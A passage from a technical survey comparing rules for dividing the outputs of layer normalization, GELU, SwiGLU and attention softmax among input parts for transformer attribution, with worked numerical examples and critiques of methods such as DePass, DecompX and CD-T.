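The part-alone rule's drawback is that it ignores the size of a part. Suppose A contributes (0.003, 0), a thousand times less than before, and B still contributes (0, 4). The first entry of the network's output falls to 0.001. But A run alone still gives 0.003/0.00212 = 1.41, because shrinking a vector shrinks its normalizer by the same factor. B then gets −1.41 in that entry to cancel A's share. Implementations add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, but this helps only when a part is very small. With ε = 10⁻⁵, A would still get 0.79.

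The same thing happens in larger vectors. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes how standardization gives every vector the length √d, where d is its number of entries. Under the part-alone rule, a phrase that supplied 1% of the stream and one that supplied 99% therefore have the same length after normalization, before the learned scale is applied, and differ only in direction.

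Kersten and colleagues chose the rule to keep all information about the irrelevant part out of the relevant part. Freezing lets some of it in, since A's frozen share of 0.85 would change if B were longer. But losing a phrase's size seems worse if the goal is to measure how much the phrase contributed. Their model applies layer normalization at several points, so the rule discards the size each time. Running the same model with frozen normalizers would show whether this contributed to their odd result for plural subjects.

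### Why the tangent shares cancel

The tangent rule fails because normalization ignores scale. Write N(x) = x/r(x), where r is the normalizer. Doubling x doubles r, so N(cx) = N(x) for any positive c. The output doesn't change when x moves along its own direction, which means that the slope in that direction is zero. If J is the matrix of slopes at x, then Jx = 0. The tangent rule gives the parts a and b the shares Ja and Jb, and these add up to

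Ja + Jb = J(a + b) = Jx = 0

The remainder is therefore the whole output. For RMSNorm, J = (1/r)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²), which removes the component of each part that lies along x and divides the rest by r.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this that includes ε. When the tangent rule passes credit backward through LayerNorm, it multiplies the total by ε/(ε + Var[x]), which is close to zero when ε is small compared with the variance. They call this a relevance collapse. In GPT-2, the residual stream lets credit bypass every normalization except the final one, so the tangent shares of all the components in a logit add up to about zero, however large the logit is.

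Their remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant when computing slopes. Multiplying these slopes by the inputs then gives the frozen shares, so the remedy takes one extra instruction in the code.

Integrated gradients is a less successful repair. Averaging the slopes along a line from zero to (3, 4) restores the correct total, but with ε = 10⁻⁵ it gives A (4.49, −2.73) and B (−3.65, 3.87). These shares are large because the slopes are very steep near zero, where the direction of a tiny vector determines the entire output. A smaller ε makes the shares even larger, so they depend mostly on a constant added to prevent division by zero.

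The tangent shares are still useful for predicting small changes. If A grows by 10%, the output changes by about (0.05, −0.04), close to a tenth of A's tangent share. Using the frozen share instead would give (0.085, 0), which leaves out the fall in the second entry.

### Components that act through the norm

Freezing the divisor gives a component no credit for changing it. Suppose the stream has a third entry, A and B contribute (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and a component C contributes (0, 0, 12). The next matrix reads only the first two entries. After RMSNorm, those entries are (1.04, 1.39) without C and (0.40, 0.53) with it. C shrinks both by more than 60%, but its share of them is zero when the divisor is frozen.

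A researcher can record C's influence separately, because the squared length of x = a + b + c splits into a·x + b·x + c·x. Order-averaging gives the same split. Here, C accounts for 144 of the 169 units. This shows which components determined the divisor, but it doesn't include that effect in their shares of the output.

Language models contain neurons that work like C. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward layer. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but they write almost entirely in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits through the final matrix. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all the logits together. The model becomes less confident, but its top prediction rarely changes.

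To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded how much the model's loss changed, once with the final divisor free to change and once with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases holding the divisor fixed left only a small fraction of the full effect. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including LLaMA2 7B. They warn that direct logit attribution, which multiplies each component's frozen share by the final matrix, would miss the mechanism.

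So freezing the final normalizer is a reasonable approximation for most neurons and a bad one for a few. The error also depends on what is being measured. Shrinking all the logits doesn't change which of two names scores higher, but it does change the probability of either name.

Attention heads affect the divisor too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, investigated why removing a head often lowers the correct token's logit by less than the head had contributed to it. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except the final normalization, they derive

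change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

where S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it. For example, take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5, and a removal that shrinks the divisor enough to make S/S′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half of the 0.5 that the frozen share predicts. A 2% change in the divisor has this much effect because it multiplies the whole logit, and the head supplied only a small piece of it.

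Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. Across several models, they estimate that the change in divisor makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They describe this figure as directional rather than precise because it varies greatly from token to token and they had to cap the percentages.

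The finding about entropy neurons is a stronger objection to freezing than the finding about heads. An entropy neuron changes the norm during normal operation, and averaging its activation reveals this effect. A head's effect on the norm may be mostly a by-product of removing the head, which puts the residual stream into a state it would not normally be in. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm during such experiments as one way to limit the disturbance.

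### How much the divisor varies

Researchers also use "freezing" for a stronger operation that replaces the normalizer with its average over many inputs, which produces a different network. The replacement is accurate only if the normalizer is nearly the same for every token.

The published measurements give a mixed picture.

- Heimersheim, citing earlier work, reports that the standard deviation of the stream varies little from input to input in GPT-2 small, except at the first token and at the marker for the end of a text, where it is much larger.
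- *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured seven models on 40 prompts each. The spread of the norms relative to their mean fell roughly with the square root of the stream's width, so a model four times as wide would have about half the relative spread. These figures are averages over layers, which could hide exceptional layers.
- *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization* reports large standard deviations in the norms at each layer, and particularly extreme growth of the norms with depth in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

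*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* cites evidence that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Frozen divisors can accommodate this growth because each normalization can have its own constant. However, a vector written early takes up a shrinking fraction of the stream, so its share under the frozen divisor gets smaller at each later normalization.

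The first token is a more serious exception. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that its norm in GPT-2 medium jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at one early layer and is nearly ten times that of other tokens. A single constant divisor therefore cannot suit both the first token and the rest.

### Removing the divisor from GPT-2

In 2025, Baroni and colleagues removed the problem by changing the network. They replaced each LayerNorm with a version that divides by a fixed average standard deviation, and continued training the model on OpenWebText, a public dataset of web pages. Everything in the replacement is linear or constant, so it splits exactly. Heimersheim had already done this for GPT-2 small, and Baroni and colleagues extended it to all four GPT-2 sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

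The replacement has to be gradual. When Heimersheim fixed all the divisors at once, the model broke and never recovered. The later procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly with every LayerNorm in place.
2. Replace the LayerNorms before the feed-forward layers one at a time, with some fine-tuning after each replacement.
3. Replace those before the attention layers in the same way, treating the path to the queries and keys separately from the path to the values.
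4. Replace the final LayerNorm.

The loss jumps after many of these replacements and then recovers. Baroni and colleagues also added a training penalty that pushes the standard deviation toward the same value at every position, because an earlier version without it worked on GPT-2 small but failed on larger models.

The table shows performance as cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better. The test text is The Pile, a large mixed dataset, excluding sequences with tokens absent from OpenWebText. The middle column is a control with the same amount of fine-tuning and every LayerNorm kept.

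| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token is about 9% lower than the original's in GPT-2 medium and 2.5% lower in GPT-2 XL. These drops are small but not trivial. For his own model, Heimersheim estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 is like shrinking GPT-2 small from 117 million parameters to 93 million. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference in the later experiments. On the unfiltered Pile, a few sequences also made the altered GPT-2 XL so overconfident that its average loss rose to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's.

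*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reached losses in the same range by gradually removing the internal LayerNorms. This method keeps the final LayerNorm, so direct logit attribution would still require freezing its divisor.

### What happened to the attribution errors

Baroni and colleagues used the altered GPT-2 small to check two common estimates. For direct logit attribution, they took each attention head's frozen share of the correct token's logit and compared it with the head's direct effect. They measured the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream, recomputing the final LayerNorm, and recording the change in the logit. The average error, as a percentage of the average size of the direct effect, was

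- 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%)
- 58% in the fine-tuned control
- 0% in the model without LayerNorm

The zero was guaranteed, because the two quantities are algebraically identical once the divisor is constant. The 49% means that in the original GPT-2 small, the frozen share is a poor estimate of how removing a head changes a logit, even with every later layer excluded.

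But 49% is probably near the upper end of the error that matters for circuits. Subtracting a head's entire output is the same as replacing it with zeros, which Rushing and Nanda say changes the norm most. The error also grows with the quantity being explained, since the change in divisor scales all of it. In the earlier example, a 2% change added 0.30 to a logit of 15, but it would add only 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on the IOI task.

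The other estimate was attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*. To approximate the effect of a patch, it multiplies the slope of the output by the difference between the original and replacement activations. The slope through LayerNorm is zero in the direction of the residual stream, so many researchers expected LayerNorm to be a main source of the method's errors. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 IOI prompts by patching the residual stream before each layer, where the approximation is known to be especially bad. They compared the errors in the model without LayerNorm with those in the fine-tuned control. Removing LayerNorm did not reduce the errors. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

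This is good evidence that other nonlinear steps cause most of the error in that setting. Softmax and the activation functions are the obvious candidates. A better rule for layer normalization would therefore probably not be enough to fix slope-based estimates, though the evidence covers only one small model and one task.

### What the altered models say about the originals

Heimersheim argues that if a model works well without LayerNorm, then freezing its divisors probably doesn't hide important behaviour. The experiments support part of this argument by showing that a language model of GPT-2's size can predict text almost as well when its divisors carry no information about the input. The divisors' contribution is therefore either minor or replaceable.

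The argument is weaker as a claim about the original models, because fine-tuning can replace a mechanism as well as reveal that it was unnecessary. The clearest case is the entropy neurons, where Baroni and colleagues located the same three in the original GPT-2 medium and in the altered one. Averaging their activations raised the original's loss but had no effect on the altered model's, so a researcher who studied only the altered model would miss what these neurons do in the original. The altered model was also more confident, with the average entropy of its predictions (a measure of how spread out they are) down from 2.86 to 2.53.

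Other internals changed as well. In the altered GPT-2 medium, the first token's norm stays between about 300 and 500, and the proportion of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention dropped from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using the altered models as stand-ins for the originals. The 2025 version concludes that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, makes the weaker claim that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance.

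For a circuit in an unaltered model, the better check is to patch a component twice, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did. If the two effects are close, the share computed with a fixed divisor misses little at that normalization.

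## Feed-forward activations: several ways to divide one GELU

Each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, and each neuron applies GELU to a sum. The function is GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. GELU is almost equal to x when x is far above zero and almost zero when x is far below zero. It curves in between, with a shallow minimum of −0.17 at x = −0.75.

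Suppose part A contributes 2 to a neuron's input and part B contributes −1. The sum is 1, so the neuron outputs GELU(1) = 0.84. Four works on transformers divide that output as follows.

- Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, draw a straight line from the origin through the point (1, 0.84) and multiply each part by its slope.
- Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, apply integrated gradients to the activation function, with zero as the baseline.
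- Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, use the tangent to the curve at the actual input.
- *DePass* puts the parts' inputs through a softmax and gives each part the resulting fraction of the output.

The table adds the two rules from contextual decomposition. All the numbers follow from the formulas by arithmetic.

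| Rule | Work | A's share (input 2) | B's share (input −1) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Modarressi and colleagues; Kobayashi and colleagues | 1.68 | −0.84 | 0 |
| Tangent | Oh and Schuler | 2.17 | −1.08 | −0.24 |
| Order-averaging | contextual decomposition for LSTMs | 1.48 | −0.64 | 0 |
| Part-alone, run on A | contextual decomposition for ReLU networks | 1.95 | −1.11 | 0 |
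| Part-alone, run on B | the same | 1.00 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Softmax allocation | *DePass* | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0 |

B's share is negative under every rule except softmax allocation, which makes it slightly positive. A researcher using softmax allocation would therefore conclude that B slightly raised the neuron's activation, while one using any of the other rules would conclude that B lowered it.

### Why integrated gradients and the proportional rule coincide

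Two of the works share a row because their rules are the same. Let the parts be x₁, …, xₙ, with sum s, and let g be the activation function. Integrated gradients moves all the parts together from zero to their actual values, so at a fraction α of the way the sum is αs. The slope of the output with respect to any part is then g′(αs). Part j's share is its input times the average slope:

IGⱼ = xⱼ ∫₀¹ g′(αs) dα = xⱼ · [g(s) − g(0)] / s

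If g(0) = 0, the share is xⱼ · g(s)/s. This is the proportional rule, and g(s)/s is the slope of the line that Modarressi and colleagues draw. The condition holds for ReLU, GELU and SiLU, but not for the sigmoid, which equals ½ at zero.

Given the same parts, the method of Kobayashi and colleagues and the earlier method split the activation identically. Kobayashi and colleagues call the straight line in the earlier method a "coarse linear approximation", say that their own method splits the activation without approximation, and leave the effect of the difference to future work. The two methods do differ in how they treat biases. Kobayashi and colleagues keep the bias as a separate part, while Modarressi and colleagues split it among the tokens according to how strongly each token's vector aligns with it. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate the integral numerically and warn that their analysis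 would take a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters, but one division per neuron gives the same shares.

For GELU, the slope g(s)/s is Φ(s), which lies between 0 and 1, so each part keeps its sign and does not grow in magnitude. Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation is monotonic, and they justify ignoring GELU's dip below zero by saying that the values there are small. This justification is unnecessary because the slope of their line stays positive in the dip.

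The shares can still be much larger than the output. If A contributes 10 to the neuron's input and B contributes −9.99, the neuron outputs about 0.005, but the shares are about 5 and −5. ReLU is worse near zero, because its proportional shares jump from (10, −9.99) to (0, 0) when B's contribution changes to −10.01, while GELU's shares hardly change.

Modarressi and colleagues mention that each part could have its own slope instead of sharing one, which might capture the activation more accurately but would need more justification. Order-averaging in effect gives each part its own slope. In the table, it multiplies A by 0.74 and B by 0.64, whereas the proportional rule multiplies both by 0.84.

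### Tests of the proportional rule

The experiments give moderate support for including the activation and say little about how to divide it. Modarressi and colleagues tested their method on BERT and RoBERTa models that classify sentences. They masked the tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell, averaged over several masking levels. An earlier method called GlobEnc had ignored the feed-forward layers. Adding them with the proportional rule increased the average fall in BERT on all four datasets, though not by much:

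- from 0.307 to 0.326 on SST-2
- from 0.498 to 0.533 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another
- from 0.342 to 0.354 on QNLI, a question-answering dataset
- from 0.401 to 0.406 on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset

The full method reached 0.627 on SST-2, compared with 0.340 for integrated gradients over the whole model. The two rules agree at a single neuron, but they can differ over several layers because the sum inside a later neuron does not grow in proportion as the input moves away from zero. The comparison is also uneven because, for the gradient methods, Modarressi and colleagues scored each token by the length of a vector, which discards the sign. Their own method keeps the sign, so it can avoid masking tokens that opposed the model's answer.

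Kobayashi and colleagues used the rule to study how feed-forward layers change the mixture of tokens in a vector. These layers can't bring in new tokens, but a token keeps more of its contribution if it falls mostly on active neurons than if it falls on inactive ones. The researchers ranked the tokens' contributions before and after the feed-forward step and subtracted the rank correlation from 1. The average over layers was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, so the step changes the ranking noticeably in both.

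They also compared integrated gradients with Shapley values on BERT-tiny, using ten inputs of up to 15 tokens, and found similar results. This is some reassurance that choosing between the proportional rule and order-averaging wouldn't overturn their findings. It isn't evidence that the shares agree, because their measure uses only the ranking of vector lengths and would barely change if shares of (1.68, −0.84) became (1.48, −0.64). They chose integrated gradients for speed. It took less than a second on each timing input, while all three Shapley implementations took more than 15 minutes on a 15-token input. An exact Shapley calculation has to consider every subset of the parts, and 15 parts have 32,768 subsets.

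### What happens to the tangent's remainder

The tangent to GELU at 1 has a slope of 1.08, so it gives A and B shares of 2.17 and −1.08. These add up to 1.08, which exceeds the output by 0.24. When A and B sum to s, the remainder (the output minus the shares) is −s²n(s), where n(s) is the height of the standard normal curve at s. The remainder is never positive, and its minimum is about −0.29, at s ≈ ±1.41.

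Oh and Schuler add this remainder to a "bias-like" vector, which also accumulates the network's biases across layers. They attribute none of it to any token. The tokens' shares and the bias-like vector together sum exactly to the logits. The name is a little misleading because the remainder depends on the neuron's input, and therefore on the tokens, whereas an ordinary bias is the same for every sentence.

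To measure a token's importance, Oh and Schuler subtract its share from the logits, apply softmax, and record how much the log-probability of the next word changes. This requires only one pass through the model, but it does not show what the model would do without the token. For example, subtracting A's tangent share from the single neuron's output gives 0.84 − 2.17 = −1.33, which is below GELU's minimum of −0.17. With B alone, the neuron would output −0.16.

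Oh and Schuler computed this measure for OPT-125M, a small open language model, and concluded that the model relies mainly on words that often occur together, and less on grammatical dependencies and phrases that refer to the same thing. OPT uses ReLU, for which the tangent and proportional rules coincide, so these results don't test the tangent rule on GELU.

The tangent rule can also reverse signs, because the slope of GELU is negative below −0.75. With inputs of 1 and −2, which sum to −1, the tangent shares are −0.08 and 0.17, while the proportional shares are 0.16 and −0.32. As with layer normalization, the tangent shares predict the effect of a small change but do not explain well how the neuron came to be near zero.

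### Why softmax allocation cannot show opposition

*DePass* calculates each part's input to the neuron, aₘ, and gives that part the fraction

αₘ = exp(aₘ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

of the neuron's output. For inputs of 2 and −1, the fractions are 95% and 5%.

Exponentials are always positive, so every fraction is positive and every share has the same sign as the output. A part that pushes against the neuron gets a smaller share. However strongly B pushed against the neuron, its share would move closer to zero without changing sign.

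The positive share for B is hard to defend as a matter of convention. Removing B raises the neuron's output from 0.84 to 1.95, and adding B to an empty input lowers the output from 0 to −0.16. B's effect is negative in both orders, so any average over the orders is also negative.

A token's final score can still be negative under *DePass*, because the neuron's output may lower the score of the answer. But then A and B both get negative scores from that neuron, even though B reduced its activation and so helped the answer. The allocation is even stranger when the neuron's output is slightly negative. If A contributes 1 to the input and B contributes −2, the output is −0.16, and softmax allocation assigns −0.15 of it to A, even though A pushed the input upward.

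The rule also gives credit to parts that contribute nothing. If we add a third part with an input of 0, it gets a share of 0.10, which is more than B gets. With 98 such parts, A's share falls from 0.80 to 0.06. The proportional rule and order-averaging give these parts exactly zero. This matters for long prompts because they have one part per token. In these models, later tokens contribute nothing to earlier positions, but the published formula would still give them credit there unless the code excludes them.

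As with order-averaging, the shares depend on how the parts are grouped. In one example from *DePass*, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the three tokens of "Darrieux" scored 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, a total of 6.05. The word scored 4.12 when it was treated as a single part from the start. In another example, the two tokens of "Catalonia" scored a total of 7.43, and the whole word scored 6.38. The method's frozen attention weights and normalizers act linearly on the parts, so the difference must come from the softmax allocation. The proportional rule would give the same total for a word either way.

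### Gated units

Many recent language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use SwiGLU instead of GELU. A SwiGLU neuron computes two sums and multiplies them:

m = SiLU(u) · v, where SiLU(u) = u · σ(u)

The sums u and v come from two different linear maps of the same stream, and SiLU(u) is called the gate. Dividing the output requires a rule for the product of the gate and v as well as a rule for the activation.

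One option is to freeze the gate and divide v, so part A gets SiLU(u) · v_A. This is exact, but it gives no credit for opening the gate. Another is to give each factor half the credit:

A's share = ½ · SiLU(u) · v_A + ½ · (A's share of SiLU(u)) · v

For a plain product without an activation, halving is the same as order-averaging, since it divides each cross term equally.

To see how much these rules can differ, suppose A contributes 2 to u and nothing to v, while B contributes −1 to u and 1 to v. The gate is SiLU(1) = 0.73, and the output is also 0.73. A makes the gate positive, and B supplies all of v, which the gate multiplies.

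| Rule | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gate | 0 | 0.73 |
| Half to each factor, proportional rule for SiLU | 0.73 | 0 |
| Order-averaging over the whole unit | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients over the whole unit | 0.80 | −0.07 |

Freezing gives all the credit to B, and halving gives it all to A. B gets nothing under halving because its positive credit for the content cancels its negative credit for pushing the gate closed. Neither answer is clearly wrong. Freezing is suitable for tracing where the content came from, and halving is better for explaining why it got through.

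Kobayashi and colleagues list SwiGLU among the activations their decomposition covers, but their formula takes a single sum as input, and SwiGLU has two. Integrated gradients can still be applied to SwiGLU, but the equivalence with the proportional rule does not hold, for the same reason.

*DePass* tests Llama and Qwen models but writes each neuron as an activation of one sum, so its formula doesn't show which of these models' two sums the softmax uses. In the example, using u would give A 0.70 and B 0.03, while using v would give A 0.20 and B 0.53.

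### The token-removal comparison

*DePass* compares its rule with two alternatives, using Llama-2-7b-chat and the same prompts for all three. The prompts came from Known_1000, a set of factual statements to complete, such as "Audible.com is owned by". Each rule produced a score for every token in the prompt. One test removed the top-scoring tokens, and the other kept only those tokens. Both measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, as a percentage of its original value.

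The first alternative, "linear-norm", subtracts the smallest input from all the inputs and divides the results by their total. For inputs of 2 and −1, it gives A all of the 0.84 and B nothing, so it can't show opposition either. The second, "linear-weighted", is described only in words but appears to be the proportional rule.

Each cell gives the change for softmax allocation, then linear-norm, then linear-weighted.

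| Fraction of tokens | Remove the top tokens (higher is better) | Keep only the top tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.8 / 64.8 / 59.4 | 97.8 / 98.3 / 98.3 |
| 20% | 87.1 / 73.6 / 66.8 | 96.9 / 97.1 / 97.7 |
| 50% | 98.2 / 96.6 / 92.4 | 81.6 / 87.7 / 92.3 |
| 90% | 99.2 / 99.0 / 98.6 | 43.5 / 54.9 / 71.6 |

Softmax allocation performs best at every level shown, and also at the five other levels in the test that keeps only the top tokens. The differences are clearest at the 10% level for removal and the 90% level for keeping. Because these prompts are short, 10% is about one token, so the 10% removal result largely measures whether a rule ranks the right token first, which softmax allocation does better than the alternatives for this model.

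That is useful evidence for anyone who wants to rank tokens, but weak evidence about how to divide a neuron's output, because the test uses only the final ranking. Every rule in the GELU table ranks A above B, so removing tokens could not distinguish the rules at that neuron. The differences in test results come from shares accumulated over many neurons and layers, and a rule with questionable individual shares could still produce a good ranking. *DePass* acknowledges the rule's "heuristic origin".

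The accumulation may also explain the result. Under the proportional rule, two opposing parts can have shares many times larger than the neuron's output, and small errors in them could scramble the ranking after 32 layers, whereas under softmax allocation no share exceeds the output. This explanation would match Singh and colleagues' experience with order-averaging in deep image networks. But it is untested, because *DePass* does not report the size of the shares under each rule.

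The test may also disadvantage the proportional rule because it measures the absolute value of the change. If removing a token raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.5, that counts the same as a fall from 0.3 to 0.1. Suppose a rule correctly identifies tokens that oppose the answer and gives them the lowest scores. The test that keeps the top 90% of tokens removes those tokens, the probability rises, and the rise counts against the rule. The published averages combine rises with falls, so they don't show how much of the 71.6 comes from this effect. Repeating the test with signed changes would be an easy way to find out.

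Removing tokens also breaks sentences, which may itself lower a model's confidence. Modarressi and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing tokens with BERT's mask symbol, which BERT had seen throughout its training, but Llama-2 has no such symbol. The problem affects all three rules, so it probably changes the size of the drops more than their order.

The other experiments in *DePass* test the method as a whole. In one, a false statement in the prompt lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy on factual questions from 57.5% to 10.2%. A linear classifier flagged the tokens whose internal states looked untruthful. Removing the flagged tokens, as an earlier method does, raised accuracy to 25.7%. Using the decomposition to trace the flagged states to their source tokens, and removing the same number of those instead, raised it to 43.1%. Tracing did better for all six models on these questions,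 but worse for two of the six on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. Softmax allocation is evidently good enough to find influential tokens in many cases. No version of this experiment used the proportional rule, so the contribution of the allocation itself is unknown.

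## Softmax: running one part of the scores by itself

Three steps inside an attention head mix parts: the product of queries and keys, the softmax that turns the resulting scores into weights, and the product of weights and values. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies the part-alone rule to all three. Its method, CD-T, keeps contextual decomposition's relevant part β and irrelevant part γ, but β can start as the output of one attention head instead of a phrase. CD-T then measures how much of β reaches a later component or the logits.

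### The attention equations in order

At every attention head on the way, CD-T does the following:

1. It multiplies β and γ separately by the query, key and value matrices, so that each query, key and value has a relevant and an irrelevant part.
2. It computes relevant scores from the relevant queries and keys alone: β_score = β_query · β_key / √d, where d is the length of a key. The rest of the full score goes to γ_score.
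3. It applies softmax to the relevant scores alone: β_weight = softmax(β_score). The difference between the real weights and these goes to γ_weight.
4. It multiplies the relevant weights by the relevant values and adds up the results over positions. The rest of the head's output is irrelevant.
5. It multiplies both parts by the output matrix.

In GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so each softmax covers only those positions.

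The query-key product expands into four terms, and three of them are assigned to the irrelevant part, including both cross terms between β and γ. The product of the attention weights and the values is split the same way. Kersten and colleagues had already used the softmax rule in 2021, for a recurrent network with a single attention head.

The part-alone rule has an advantage over order-averaging because its result doesn't depend on how the network's operations are grouped. Running one step on β and the next step on the result gives the same answer as running both steps together on β, whereas order-averaging gave different shares for different groupings of x₁x₂x₃. If a later head had no biases, its relevant output under CD-T would be exactly what it produces when β is its entire input. But β is the output of one earlier head, and the later head never receives that output alone.

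### Dividing a bias by size

The query, key, value and output steps can also add a bias, which CD-T divides by the rule that Singh and colleagues introduced for linear layers. For a matrix W and a bias b, each entry of the relevant part becomes

Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

and the irrelevant part gets Wγ plus the rest of b. Suppose Wβ = 2, Wγ = 1 and b = 0.6. The relevant part gets 0.4 of the bias and the irrelevant part gets 0.2, which makes them 2.4 and 1.2. The ratio is still two to one. Hsu and colleagues describe this as the purpose of the rule: the bias shouldn't affect the relative magnitudes of the two parts.

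The rule only achieves this when the two parts have the same sign. If Wγ is −1 instead of 1, the parts become 2.4 and −0.8, and the ratio of their sizes rises to three to one. With a bias of 3, they become 4 and 0, so the irrelevant part disappears. The rule also weakens the separation between the parts, because β's share of the bias depends on the size of γ.

### Sources that change only the values

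Softmax never returns zeros. If every score is zero, it gives each of n positions a weight of 1/n. This is a problem for a source that affects what a head copies but not which positions it attends to.

Suppose a head attends to ten positions and gives one of them a weight of 0.9. Source A supplies the value at that position and contributes nothing to any query or key. A's relevant scores are therefore all zero, and their softmax gives each position a weight of 0.1. CD-T multiplies A's value by 0.1, while frozen attention would multiply it by 0.9, so A's share is nine times smaller under CD-T.

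CD-T can also give a source too much weight. The other nine positions each have an actual weight of about 0.011, but a source that supplies the value at one of them also gets 0.1, about nine times the actual weight. So unless the source itself contributes to the scores, CD-T can't distinguish a position with a high attention weight from one with a low weight.

A small contribution to the scores, run by itself, barely changes the weights. In this example, the head gives the relevant position a weight of 0.9 if its score is 4.39 and the other scores are zero. If A also supplied a tenth of the query and a tenth of the key, in the same directions as the rest, its score for that position would be a hundredth of the full score, or 0.044, and the weight would rise only from 0.100 to 0.104.

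Subtracting the uniform 1/n from the relevant weights wouldn't solve the problem, because A would then get nothing. A's value enters the output multiplied by weights that other sources produced, and CD-T assigns that product to γ. Murdoch and colleagues made the same choice for LSTM gates. Applied to attention, the generalized assignment by Jumelet and colleagues would use the actual weights.

### Sources that act through the queries

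The result is even worse for a source that affects only a head's queries. Its relevant keys and values are zero, so its relevant output is also zero, no matter how much the source changes where the head attends.

The S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which act on the Name Movers' queries, come close to this case. An S-Inhibition head's output at the final word has no effect on the keys and values for the names, which are at earlier positions. Under the equations, the head's credit can therefore reach a Name Mover only to the extent that the final word attends to itself. The steering away from "Bob" is a product of a relevant query and an irrelevant key, so all of it goes to γ.

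Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that three S-Inhibition heads scored highly for relevance to the Name Movers, along with some other heads. The score may only reflect how much these heads write at the final word. That would fit their observation that the plots looked similar when they measured relevance to the query, key or value vectors instead of the heads' outputs. If the score captured how the S-Inhibition heads work, the queries should stand out. It's also possible that the implementation departs from the printed equations.

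### Layer normalization, GELU and opposite signs

Hsu and colleagues give equations for attention but no formula for layer normalization or GELU. For other modules they refer readers to Murdoch and colleagues, who split activation functions by order-averaging, and to Singh and colleagues, who use the part-alone rule. The general principle of Hsu and colleagues, that β should receive only the terms that depend on β alone, suggests the part-alone rule throughout.

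The missing rule for layer normalization matters for attention because GPT-2 normalizes the stream before computing queries and keys. With a frozen normalizer, a small β stays small, so its relevant scores are close to zero and its relevant weights are close to uniform. If layer normalization instead runs on β alone, it scales β up to the length of a normalized stream, and the relevant scores can be as large as the real ones. The head then attends to the positions that β alone would match.

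The appendix adds another splitting rule because the calculation can become numerically unstable after many steps, especially where β and γ have opposite signs. In those entries, Hsu and colleagues set one part to zero and give the other the sum. Shares of 2 and −1 become either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1 (they don't specify which). This stops large opposing shares from building up, but it also removes the evidence that one part opposed the other. Depending on how often it applies, this rule could affect the results as much as the softmax rule does.

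### The circuits CD-T finds

To build a circuit, CD-T works backward from the logits. It takes each earlier attention head in turn and splits that head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts, which becomes γ, and the deviation from that average, which becomes β. For the IOI task, the reference prompts are the ones with three unrelated names. CD-T then carries both parts forward to the current targets and scores the head by

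R = Σ ‖β_target‖ / ‖γ_target‖

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries and the sum runs over the targets. The highest-scoring heads join the circuit and become the next targets. A pruning step removes any head whose absence improves the circuit's performance, and the process stops when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving.

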